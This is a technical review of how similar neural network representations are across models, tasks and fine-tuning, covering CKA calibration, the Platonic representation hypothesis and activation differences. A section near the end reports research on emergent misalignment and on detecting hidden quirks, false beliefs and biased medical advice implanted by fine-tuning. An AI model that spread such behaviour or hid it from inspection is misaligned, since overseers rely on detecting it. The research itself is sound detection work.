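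Descents and recoils are one related pair. The recoils of a permutation are the descents of its inverse, which lists the position of each number. For example, the inverse of [3, 1, 4, 2] is [2, 4, 1, 3], which has one descent, so the original has one recoil. When Meng and colleagues gave a permutation to the descents model and its inverse to the recoils model, CKA was higher than when both models received the same permutation. The appropriate transformation raised CKA for all eight relations, and a deliberately wrong transformation always gave a lower CKA than the appropriate one. One model's representation of a permutation therefore partly matched the other model's representation of the transformed permutation.

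All these values are low. With a width of 256 and 4,096 permutations, the chance level of CKA can be as high as about 0.06, so 0.09 is only slightly above chance. This may be partly because Meng and colleagues used the last layer's output just before the name of the property. In a Transformer, the last layer's output at a given position is used only to predict the next token. Here that token is the property's name, which does not depend on the permutation, so training does little to directly shape how this output represents the permutation.

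Another experiment kept the number of tasks at four per model and varied how closely the two models' tasks were related. The two sets of properties never overlapped, but from zero to four of the properties in one set were mathematically related to a property in the other.

| Related pairs between the two sets | Mean CKA |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2935 |
| 1 | 0.2752 |
| 2 | 0.2662 |
| 4 | 0.3648 |

As the number of related pairs increased, CKA rose at every step in only one of 12 combinations of property set and random start. CKA was on average 0.07 higher with four related pairs than with none, with a standard deviation of 0.21, and it was higher in seven of the 12 combinations. This much variation could hide a moderate effect of relatedness, so the result is inconclusive.

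All four averages are well above those of the single-property models, as the multitask hypothesis predicts. However, the two experiments used different sets of properties, and Meng and colleagues did not design them for this comparison.

Relatedness had a clearer effect on learning new tasks. After training on eight integer tasks, including "add one", a Transformer reached 72% accuracy on "subtract one" with only 20 examples. Accuracy fell to 17% when "add one" was missing from the eight. A model trained on 16 tasks, including "add one", reached only 21%.

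### What changed along with the tasks

None of these experiments changes the number of tasks and nothing else.

| Experiment | What varied | What stayed fixed | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| City tasks | 1 to 3 tasks | 42 million training rows in total | Distinct rows rose from 1 to 3 million, and rows per task fell from 42 to 14 million |
| Integers and permutations | 1 to 16 tasks | 20,000 training steps | Examples per task fell from 1.28 million to 80,000 |
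| Sets of four properties | Related pairs | Number of tasks | Which properties the models learned |
| Tree of environments | Weights that differ between environments | Environments and samples | How well the sparsity penalty suited the data |

The total amount of training was equal and the single-task models reached high accuracy, which supports Park's emphasis on task diversity. But a model with two tasks had twice as many distinct examples, since it went through two million rows 21 times, while a model with one task went through one million rows 42 times. A single-task model with two million distinct rows and a model with two equivalent tasks, such as distance in miles and in kilometres, would be useful controls.

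Meng and colleagues have the opposite problem, because their models practise each task less as the number of tasks grows. Accuracy on addition fell from 86% with eight tasks to 35% with 16. A hypothesis about models that are competent at all their tasks does not apply to a model that has not learned them. One control doubled the number of training steps for 16 integer tasks, which gave each task as much practice as in the eight-task model. Accuracy on "subtract one" rose from 21% to 36%, still half that of the eight-task model, so less practice explains only part of the gap. This control tested how well models learned a new task, and there was no equivalent for CKA.

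The order of tasks also matters. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), 20 pairs of networks started from identical weights. One network in each pair learned task A and then task B, while the other learned them in the reverse order. Both then trained on task C, with the same batches in the same order. Their behaviour became similar, but their representations, compared with CKA, remained different until the experiment ended, though longer training might have removed the difference.

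The two networks in each pair had trained on the same three tasks, so the number of tasks cannot explain why they differed. Park's models trained on a mixture of tasks from the start, and the arrangement of the cities was nearly final after about 15% of training. If early training usually settles the arrangement, training on varied tasks together may produce more agreement between models than training on them one after another.

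### Why two or three tasks were enough for the cities

The evidence for the plateau in the city world comes from two task counts, two and three. With seven tasks, two models that share no task can train on at most three each, so the experiment could not include disjoint sets of four or more.

The city world also has only two hidden coordinates. The linear and yes-or-no theorems require at least as many tasks as hidden coordinates, so two suitable tasks can be enough for a map. Park's tasks don't exactly meet the conditions of either theorem, so it may be a coincidence that the plateau starts at two tasks in a world with two coordinates. Even so, we shouldn't expect two or three tasks to be enough in a world with many more hidden coordinates.

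Every city task also involves both coordinates, so any two tasks depend on the same hidden information. Natural tasks are often narrower. Suppose the world has 1,000 factors and each task depends on ten of them, chosen at random. Two models trained on three tasks each would need about 30 factors apiece, with fewer than one in common on average. Both could therefore perform perfectly while representing almost none of the same factors. A model would need at least 100 tasks to cover all 1,000 factors, and far more if the factors are chosen at random.

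The permutation results are consistent with this. An ordering of up to 30 items can't be naturally described by two numbers, and with four properties per model, the mean CKA stayed below 0.37. This figure is only loosely comparable to Park's 0.85, because the permutation models trained on far fewer examples and the two studies measured different layers.

The number of named tasks also does not measure the diversity of natural data. A single classification task with 1,000 classes can constrain up to 999 directions of an embedding, and next-token prediction can constrain every direction. A language model trained on one objective may therefore be subject to more independent constraints than a model trained on dozens of narrow tasks.

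## How far varied data explains the similarity of large pretrained models

Park and others could choose how many tasks their small models learned, but researchers studying existing large models have to work out which differences in architecture, objective and data matter without being able to control them. Huh and colleagues started the current debate by arguing that such models are becoming more alike, and that varied data is one of the reasons.

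### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The Platonic representation hypothesis is that networks trained with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on one statistical model of reality. It is named after Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. A photograph and its caption would be two shadows of the same scene. As models learn from more data and for more tasks, they need representations that capture more of the reality that produced the data. Huh and colleagues therefore expect representations to become more similar as models get larger and their data and tasks become more diverse.

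The first comparison covered 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training set, using the mutual nearest-neighbour score on photographs of places. Models that transferred well to a range of other visual tasks had similar representations, while the representations of weak models varied more.

They then compared vision models with language models on captioned images from Wikipedia. The vision model processed the image, the language model processed the caption, and the score measured how many neighbours the two representations had in common. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with vision models.

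Huh and colleagues acknowledge that different inputs can carry different information. Touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour, so a model of touch and a model of vision may never match completely. The result also depended on which similarity score was used. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) note in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that Huh and colleagues saw only a very weak trend with CKA, even among models of the same kind of input.

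If the models do agree, there are at least four possible explanations, and each calls for a different comparison.

| Explanation | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Varied data leave few solutions | Equal amounts of data with different diversity, same architecture |
| The models learned from the same documents | Similar data with and without common documents |
| The architectures are alike | Untrained networks, or different architectures on the same data |
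| The test inputs make models look alike | The same models on different inputs |

Before any of these comparisons, though, the scores themselves need checking, because some of the apparent convergence comes from the way researchers compute them.

### How calibration works

Larger models tend to be wider, which raises the chance level of CKA. Gröger and colleagues identify a further problem with depth. Researchers don't know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304. The highest of many chance values tends to exceed the highest of a few, so deeper models look more alike even if they are unrelated.

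Their correction estimates how high the reported score would be by chance:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, s.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that images no longer go with their own captions. Use the same shuffle for all layers, recompute every score and again keep the highest.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times, for example 200.
4. Sort the 201 scores, including s, from lowest to highest. The 191st is the threshold τ, which about 5% of the scores exceed.
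5. The calibrated score is (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

For example, the raw score can rise with model size while the calibrated score falls. A pair of small models with s = 0.40 and τ = 0.25 has a calibrated score of 0.20, and a pair of larger models with s = 0.50 and τ = 0.40 has a calibrated score of 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied the procedure to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 captioned images. Some models had eight times as many coordinates as there were images. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language model's capability.

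| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (the error left after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour score | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no agreement after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that capable models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

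### Whether global structure also converges

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The comparison lacks a global measure that ignores exact distances.

They use the minimum spanning tree for this purpose, which connects all the inputs using links with the smallest possible total length. The score is the share of links that two representations have in common, whatever the lengths of those links. On the same 204 pairs, this score stayed above chance after calibration and generally rose with model size. It also closely followed the nearest-neighbour score, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

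You and colleagues then gave each shared road less weight the more its length differed between the two models. When a 10% difference cut the weight to 0.39, the local score kept 39% of its original value and the global score 35%. The rise with model size also weakened as the lengths were required to match more closely. They conclude that models converge on the relations among inputs at both the local and global scales, but much less on the distances between them.

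Shi and colleagues doubt that the minimum spanning tree captures as much global structure as it seems to. The tree always includes the link from each point to its nearest neighbour, and in their measurements these links made up about 88% of the links that two models shared. The tree score therefore mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1. In nearly all pairs of models, the remaining shared links were more numerous than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that their number rises with model size.

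They also question whether calibration really removes the CKA trend. The average CKA after shuffling n inputs is

√(P_X P_Y) / (n − 1),

where P is a layer's effective dimension. It equals 10, for example, if the variance is spread evenly over ten directions. Some layers thus have a much higher chance level than others. Suppose two matching layers have a CKA of 0.5 and a chance level of 0.1, while two other layers have a CKA of 0.45 and a chance level of 0.4. The reported maximum is 0.5, but the threshold is about 0.4, because the highest shuffled scores come from the other layers. The calibrated score is then 0.17. Calibrating the matching layers alone would give 0.44.

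Shi and colleagues measured the effect in four families of language models, as the correlation between model size and the highest CKA with vision models.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

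The trend held in Pythia, where CKA grew faster than the threshold. With the layer fixed in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibration did not reverse the trend in any family. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA rows cover only three model sizes each, too few for statistical significance. Still, the table is good evidence that the result can depend on the procedure, so global convergence remains an open question.

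Even the local trend can depend on how the activations are processed. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme activations before rescaling each vector to length 1. With the extremes cut off and the chance level subtracted, the nearest-neighbour score at the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models had a correlation of 0.84 with model size. When Shi and colleagues only rescaled the vectors, the correlation was −0.92.

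None of these measurements tests the linear identifiability theorems directly, because the theorems don't predict high neighbour scores or high CKA. CCA would be a better test, except for models with more coordinates than there are test inputs.

### Shared architecture and the untrained baseline

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models from eight families with untrained versions of the same architectures, whose representations cannot come from training data. The test inputs were 800 problems from four benchmarks on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions.

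| Models | CKA | Nearest-neighbour score, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.864 | 0.592 |
| Trained | 0.612 | 0.435 |

The untrained models were more alike than the trained ones on both measures. Usama and Chang conclude that the features Transformers share make the models highly similar at first, and that training then makes them less similar.

The CKA figures only weakly support this conclusion, because they are not corrected for chance. Two unrelated sets of 800 random vectors with 2,048 coordinates each would have a CKA of about 0.72. Untrained networks may well spread their variance more evenly than trained ones, which would give them a higher chance level.

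The nearest-neighbour scores are harder to dismiss, since chance would give only 5/799, or about 0.006. Recognising which benchmark a problem came from would not explain them either, because two models that picked neighbours at random from the 200 problems in the same benchmark would score about 0.025. The untrained networks must agree on finer details, probably each problem's words and length. An untrained Transformer still mixes the vectors of the tokens it receives, so two problems that share many tokens are likely to end up close together whatever the random weights are.

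The baseline similarity between untrained networks thus depends on the test inputs as well as the architecture, so high similarity between trained models is not by itself evidence that their data shaped them in the same way. A study would need to show that trained models agree more than untrained networks do on the same inputs, or that they agree in a way untrained networks could not.

Training data may still have a unifying effect. Training may replace agreement about words with agreement about meaning, which could lower the overall score while making the remaining agreement more interesting. Inputs with no words in common are a better test of this. For example, a photograph and its caption share no tokens, so token overlap does not explain the agreement between vision and language models.

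Usama and Chang also found that models' representations are more similar in earlier layers than in later ones. They divided each model at the first layer from which a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. This fits their view that models are more alike in how they encode inputs than in how they reason about them.

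### The choice of test inputs

How similar the same models look depends on the inputs. In the trained models, Usama and Chang measured a CKA of 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. If models converged because they had all found the correct account of reality, one would expect them to be more similar on the problems that more of them solved. Mathematics did show that pattern, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. They suggest that there are fewer ways to succeed at mathematical problems, which resembles the contravariance principle, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

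The nearest-neighbour score also falls as the number of inputs grows. Shi and colleagues computed it with k = 10 on sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. The table uses their median slopes to show how much the score falls each time the number of photographs doubles.

| Models compared | Fall per doubling |
|---|---|
| Vision model and language model | 33% |
| Two different vision models | 14% |
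| Two training runs of Pythia-410M | 1% |
| Unrelated representations | 50% |

The median score between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but the chance level fell faster, so the score went from about twice chance to about 14 times chance. The representations from two runs of one language model still match on the finer distinctions that a larger set tests, while those of a vision model and a language model match mainly on coarse ones. The two runs share both their data and their architecture, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them accounts for the finer match.

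*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that the training objective is a crucial factor in whether similarities between models measured on one set of images hold on another. A ranking of model pairs by their similarity on a single test set may therefore change on other images.

### Frequent and rare words

Separate runs of one language model are a simpler case, because the data and the architecture stay the same. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the predictions of five runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They measured the KL divergence between the runs' next-token probabilities, averaged over 4,662 positions in ordinary text.

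Until about step 16 of training, all the runs gave nearly equal probabilities to all tokens. By step 256 they had learned how common each token is, and their predictions agreed closely. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they began to use the preceding text in different ways, and the divergence between them rose sharply. In the larger models, it then slowly fell. The smallest models ended about as far apart as they had begun, although their loss had fallen throughout.

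The runs' predictions agreed much more for some kinds of token than for others. They agreed well where the next word was frequent or grammatical, such as "the" or "of", and less well where it was a noun, verb or adjective. Where the next token was rare, the predictions differed more at the end of training than at the start. Predictions were also consistent for tokens that were very easy for the trained model to predict, but among harder tokens, the degree of difficulty had little effect on consistency.

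These differences are in predictions, not representations, but the theorem of Roeder and colleagues guarantees a linear relation between representations only for inputs on which predictions agree. It therefore gives the least support for such a relation where the next word is rare. The result also shows that a large and varied corpus does not determine a small model's predictions, since models of all five sizes learned from the same data and only the larger ones converged again.

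Bangachev and colleagues found a related pattern in representations of common English words. They compared language models with text-embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, and the nearest-neighbour score was higher for more frequent words. In their statistical model, each representation contains a common signal and an error that shrinks with the square root of the word's frequency, so a word that occurs four times as often has half the error.

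That explanation concerns the amount of data, but frequent words also appear in more kinds of sentences, and that variety could instead determine their representations. One could separate the effects of frequency and variety by comparing words that occur in many subjects with equally frequent words that occur in only a few.

### Shared documents and separate corpora

Many large models train on the same web pages, which might explain why their representations are similar. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, using small image classifiers, autoencoders and language models. They trained pairs of models with the same architecture on data sets of equal size and varied the share of examples the two sets shared from 0 to 100%. Similarity, measured by CKA, generally rose with the overlap on both familiar and unfamiliar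 kinds of test data, though the autoencoders were a partial exception.

Small models that go through the same images dozens of times may depend on individual examples more than large language models do. In *Double Trouble* (2026), language models each learned English and one of eight other languages. Training them on separate sets of English documents instead of the same ones changed the median overlap between neighbours by at most 0.028, but the choice of the other language did affect how they represented concepts in English. The kind of text therefore seems to matter more than the particular documents.

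In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared language models whose training data had almost no overlap. Each model had learned a single language from its own corpus, with its own vocabulary, and English made up at most 0.1% of the non-English corpora. For translated sentences in nine languages, the average CKA between models was 0.78, compared with 0.17 when each sentence was paired with the wrong translation.

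After fitting a single rotation on about 4,000 translated pairs, Zhou and colleagues could find the correct translation of a new sentence as its nearest neighbour 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. With a general linear map, the squared error was smaller (0.44 instead of 0.69), but they found the correct translation less often (81.4%). The angles between sentences are therefore similar in the two spaces, although the distances do not match exactly.

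The rotated activations also carried information that the German model could use. Zhou and colleagues gave this model a sentence about the capital of one country, but replaced its activations at the country's name with the English model's rotated activations for another country. The probability of the other country's capital rose in 85% of cases, compared with 98% when the replacement came from the German model itself and about half when the activations were random. Zhou and colleagues describe this as flipping the prediction, but they counted any rise in probability, however small.

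The models in this experiment shared an architecture, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the CKA comparison with five models of about a billion parameters from different research groups. The average CKA was 0.71, compared with 0.18 for wrong translations. The English and Chinese Pythia models, which have the same basic design, had a CKA of 0.70, but the English model was closer to a Portuguese model (0.84) and an Italian one (0.82) from other groups. Similarity in language apparently mattered more here than similarity in architecture. Across the 36 language pairs in the main experiment, CKA was also lower for pairs whose syntax differed more.

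These results are the best evidence that agreement does not require shared documents. Simpler cues than meaning could still contribute, because translations tend to have similar lengths and often keep names and numbers. Shuffling the pairs removes both these cues and the match in meaning, so the shuffled control can't separate their effects. Untrained versions of the same models would be another useful baseline.

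Vision models provide similar evidence. Huh and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which Lenc and Vedaldi used a linear map and a shift to connect the early layers of a network trained on ImageNet objects to the later layers of one trained on photographs of places. The combined network still performed well, and the early layers were more interchangeable than the later ones. Huh and colleagues also cite Conwell and colleagues (2022) as showing that training data strongly affects how well models match the brain, which is a different kind of agreement from agreement between models.

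### What remains for varied data

The evidence that diversity itself matters is more indirect. The capable vision models that Huh and colleagues compared probably had more varied data than the weak ones, but they may also have been larger and had more data in common. In the experiment with separate languages, CKA rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. The architecture stayed the same from 5 to 10 megabytes and from 100 to 1,000, so the increases in CKA over those ranges are evidence that learning contributes to the agreement. But a larger corpus contains both more text and more kinds of text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

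Li and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of tasks. They created 800,000 pictures, each with a coloured shape and a digit, and trained pairs of ResNet-18 classifiers on the same pictures with different labels.

| Labels for the two models | Number of classes |
|---|---|
| Shape / digit | 8 / 10 |
| Two attributes each, one in common | 80 / 80 or 80 / 100 |
| All three attributes for both | 800 / 800 |

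CKA rose from the top row to the bottom, which Li and colleagues attribute to the growing overlap between the tasks. But each model's own task also became more diverse. Eight classes can constrain at most seven dimensions of the 512-dimensional embedding, while 800 classes can constrain all of them. That alone should increase agreement, according to the theorem of Roeder and colleagues. A simple control would be to compare two models trained to classify only the eight shapes. If they agreed as well as two models with 800 classes, the overlap would be the better explanation.

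A comparable test for language models would train several pairs of models on corpora of the same size with no documents in common. Some pairs would be trained on text about a single subject, and others on text about many. All the models would have the same architecture, and untrained networks would provide the baseline on each set of test inputs. None of the studies above varies the diversity of the text in this way, so they do not show how much of the similarity between large models is due to diversity and how much to the amount of data.

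## How narrow fine-tuning changes a pretrained representation

A fine-tuned model starts with the pretrained model's weights, so its neurons are in the same order. Researchers can therefore compare the two models neuron by neuron, or subtract one model's activations from the other's, which would make no sense for two models trained from different random initializations.

### What narrow data leave open

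The softmax theorem relates two models' embeddings only on inputs where their predictions agree, and narrow data determine the right predictions only for inputs like those in the data. For all other inputs, the result of fine-tuning should depend on the pretrained weights and on the optimiser, the algorithm that updates them. This is an inference, because the theorem does not cover how training proceeds.

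Suppose fine-tuning has to raise the log-odds of baking words by 4 in texts about baking. The model can raise a constant b, which affects every text, or a number c, which affects only texts about baking. If all the training texts are about baking, any b and c with b + c = 4 fit perfectly. Gradient descent changes b and c at the same rate, so from b = c = 0 it stops at b = c = 2. The log-odds of baking words then also rise by 2 in a text about football, although the model could have fit the training data without this change. If training starts from b = −1 and c = 1, it stops at b = 1 and c = 3. If both start at zero but the optimiser updates c ten times as fast as b, b rises to only about 0.36.

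*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that, in a two-layer linear network with an idealised pretrained starting point, a direction whose strength is exactly zero when post-training begins stays at zero. The strength of a direction is the product of one weight from each layer, and each weight's update is proportional to the other weight, so if both are zero, neither changes. In real networks, such directions are probably weak rather than exactly zero, so they would be slow to learn but not impossible.

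*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) applies a similar idea to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful answers in one field starts to behave badly in others. The hypothesis is that the bad behavior spreads more to a new prompt if, before fine-tuning, the model represented that prompt in the same directions as the training prompts.

### A readable trace on unrelated text

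Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that narrow fine-tuning changes real models' activations even on unrelated text. They examined 33 fine-tuned language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts from invented documents, for example that a cake should bake at 450 degrees Fahrenheit. Others gave dangerous advice about medicine, sport or money, or played a game in which they hinted at a secret word.

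The researchers ran each model and its original on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts. At the middle layer, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged over the texts, which gave one vector per token position:

δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original).

If fine-tuning changed the model only where its training topic came up, this vector should contain nothing about the topic.

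Patchscope, one of two methods used to read the vector, inserts a scaled copy of it into a prompt that makes the model repeat words, and records which tokens the model predicts. At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data, depending on the type of model. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers, and its tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". So the vector can reflect what a model has learned even if the training text never mentions it.

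The other method, steering, adds a scaled copy of the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generates text. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model with the risky financial training wrote about high-growth stocks.

An agent based on GPT-5 received these readings and could also send five prompts to both models. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the readings did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

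Broad fine-tuning left little or no trace of this kind. For three models trained to chat by their developers, the readings were mostly no better than the baseline, though the researchers had to guess what the chat data contained. Models adapted to a whole domain, such as biomedical images, had a faint trace. Minder and colleagues also compared some narrowly fine-tuned chat models with their versions from before chat training, so the difference included the effects of both stages. The agent still identified the narrow objective just as easily.

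### Why mixing in other data helps

In the baking example, the constant b is free because every training text is about baking. Adding texts on other subjects requires b = 0, because the log-odds of baking words should not rise in those texts. The baking texts then require c = 4. The two kinds of text give two independent equations for two unknowns. Additional contexts remove ambiguity in the same way in the identifiability theorems. On this reading, mixing in other texts helps because it restores context diversity.

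Minder and colleagues tried this remedy on three small models, adding up to 80,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 documents containing false facts. One web text for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of web texts and documents, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 out of 5 in any setting, and with twice as many web texts as documents, steering had almost no effect. But Patchscope still produced some relevant tokens in one of the models, Qwen3 1.7B. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace disappeared at the lowest ratio of web texts to documents, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

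The researchers explain the trace as overfitting. All the fine-tuning documents share a subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced only the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the original model's component. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models, so the trace had been useful there, but it lowered the loss on ordinary web text in two models, where the trace had been harmful. In Gemma 3 1B, replacing the component along almost any direction was disruptive, so its result on web text is hard to interpret.

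Overfitting in this sense and a lack of diversity are nearly the same explanation. They would differ if overfitting meant memorising individual documents, because more documents on the same subject should then weaken the trace. Instead, the trace was weaker with fewer documents. This favours a lack of diversity as the explanation, since more documents about baking add no text about other subjects. However, fewer documents also left the model with weaker false beliefs, so the trace may be smaller because the model had less training.

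General data may also help by reducing overfitting. According to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), the general text in each pretraining batch keeps a model from memorising specialised documents, whereas a model trained only on such documents overfits quickly. The mixing experiment does not separate this effect from the removal of a free constant.

### Mixing when the behaviour is equally strong

If mixing in other data also weakens what the model learns, some of the improvement is not due to diversity. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained small models to have harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters. The mixed versions were trained on equal amounts of quirk data and other data, and the researchers adjusted the training so that versions with and without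 mixing showed the quirk about equally often.

They then used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Mixing made the quirk substantially harder to identify in two of eight comparisons and substantially easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four. Some of the added data contained many duplicates, which may have made it less varied than intended.

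*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) tested the same models with a version of the Patchscope method. Only four of the models trained without mixing had more than 1% relevant tokens.

| Quirk | Training data | Relevant tokens without mixing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| False baking facts | Invented documents | 22.5% | 25.2% |
| Italian food | Invented documents | 4.6% | 0.3% |
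| Italian food | Pairs of better and worse answers | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Submarines | Example conversations | 3.1% | 0.2% |

Mixing almost eliminated the three weaker traces but not the strongest one. This supports the remedy better than the results with oracles do, although the baking documents are a clear exception. One possible reason is that keeping the quirk equally strong required changing the learning rate or the amount of data, which could have offset the benefit of mixing.

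Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that the added data can be related to the fine-tuning data. They trained models to give biased answers to medical questions, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. Each training set had 1,500 questions with the relevant trait and 500 without it, for which the model had to give the original answer. Even without mixing in unrelated data, these models had almost no trace. The model can learn from the 500 questions where the new behaviour does not apply, much as it can from the football text in the baking example. However, the models learned only to choose an answer, which may have left little for Patchscope to detect.

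A fine-tuned model may have changed elsewhere even if the trace is missing. *Diff Mining* (2026) measured differences in output scores instead of hidden activations, and found more relevant tokens than the method of Minder and colleagues at every mixing ratio up to 1:2. When Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into the dangerous advice, the trace weakened but the models still behaved badly in other areas.

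One could test directly whether the diversity of the added texts matters by adding the same number in every case but varying their range, from one unrelated subject to hundreds. If only removing the free constant matters, one added subject might be enough to hide the baking trace, but the model could then have a trace of everything that subject and baking have in common.

### Which layers change

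The trace is an average difference, the same vector for every text. CKA does not detect it because the calculation first subtracts each column's mean. A fine-tuned layer can therefore have a CKA of 1 with the original layer and still contain a readable trace.

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared published language models before and after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. In OLMo2-32B, CKA stayed above 0.98 from layer 0 to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The average activation also moved very little through most of the network but shifted sharply in the last five layers. This fine-tuning broadly taught the model to follow instructions, so the result is better evidence of what varied data preserve than of what narrow fine-tuning changes.

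Studies of narrower fine-tuning have often found a similar pattern. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) cites 2020 work in which learning a single task mainly changed BERT's top layers. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), CKA was lowest at the third-to-last layer, and the pattern was almost the same for three random seeds.

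Fine-tuning can change earlier layers more than later ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability-Guided Selective Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Centimeter-Level Flood Depth Estimation* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to estimate floodwater depth from photographs. Its similarity to the original model, measured by CKA, was lowest at layer 17, at 0.395, and was 0.68 to 0.78 in layers 23 to 38, which encode the water depth. One explanation is that the earlier layers had to reorganise the visual information before the later ones could turn it into a number.

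How much a layer changes is also a poor guide to its importance. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four language models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They estimated how much each component contributed to the task by replacing its input with one that lacked the relevant information, such as a film review with the emotional words masked. The important components were concentrated in a few layers, which were largely different from the layers whose attention patterns had changed most. The patterns also changed much more in a model with 1 billion parameters than in one with 7 billion.

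A layer can change substantially during fine-tuning and still have a very high CKA with its pretrained version. Suppose the layer has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 10 and 1, and fine-tuning replaces the lower-variance coordinate with an unrelated one of the same variance. CKA is then 100/101, or about 0.99, because it gives most weight to directions with large variance. Mean CCA, which weights both coordinates equally, is 0.5. A CKA of 0.98 is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning preserved the main arrangement of the inputs, but not that it preserved every feature.

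### Stable activations, changed features

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) shows how much the choice of measure matters. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. He then compared each token's activations before and after fine-tuning by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. He also compared the features that a sparse autoencoder found in the same activations.

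A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₘwₘ.

Here b is a constant vector, the w's are the dictionary's directions, and each z measures how strongly a feature is active. A z is set to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, so most of the z's are zero for any given token. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as program code or polite refusals. Chopra used dictionaries with up to 262,144 features for activations with 1,152 coordinates. Google had trained these dictionaries on the original model, and Chopra kept them fixed.

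The table gives the similarities at the end of training for the largest dictionary.

| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

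One reason the measures can disagree so strongly is that activation vectors often have a large part in common. Suppose fine-tuning changes an activation from (10, 1) to (10, −1). The cosine similarity is 99/101, or 0.98, although the second coordinate has reversed. An autoencoder with b = (10, 0) subtracts the common part, leaving 1 and −1 in the second coordinate. If one feature responds to values above 0.5 and another to values below −0.5, fine-tuning switches the first off and the second on, so the feature activations before and after have a cosine similarity of zero.

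The other reason is that the feature responds only when the second coordinate is above 0.5. If that coordinate falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the activation barely changes, but the feature switches off. Comparing features can therefore overstate a small change, just as comparing activations can understate a large one. A cosine of 0.96 also suggests a closer match than there is, because it corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees.

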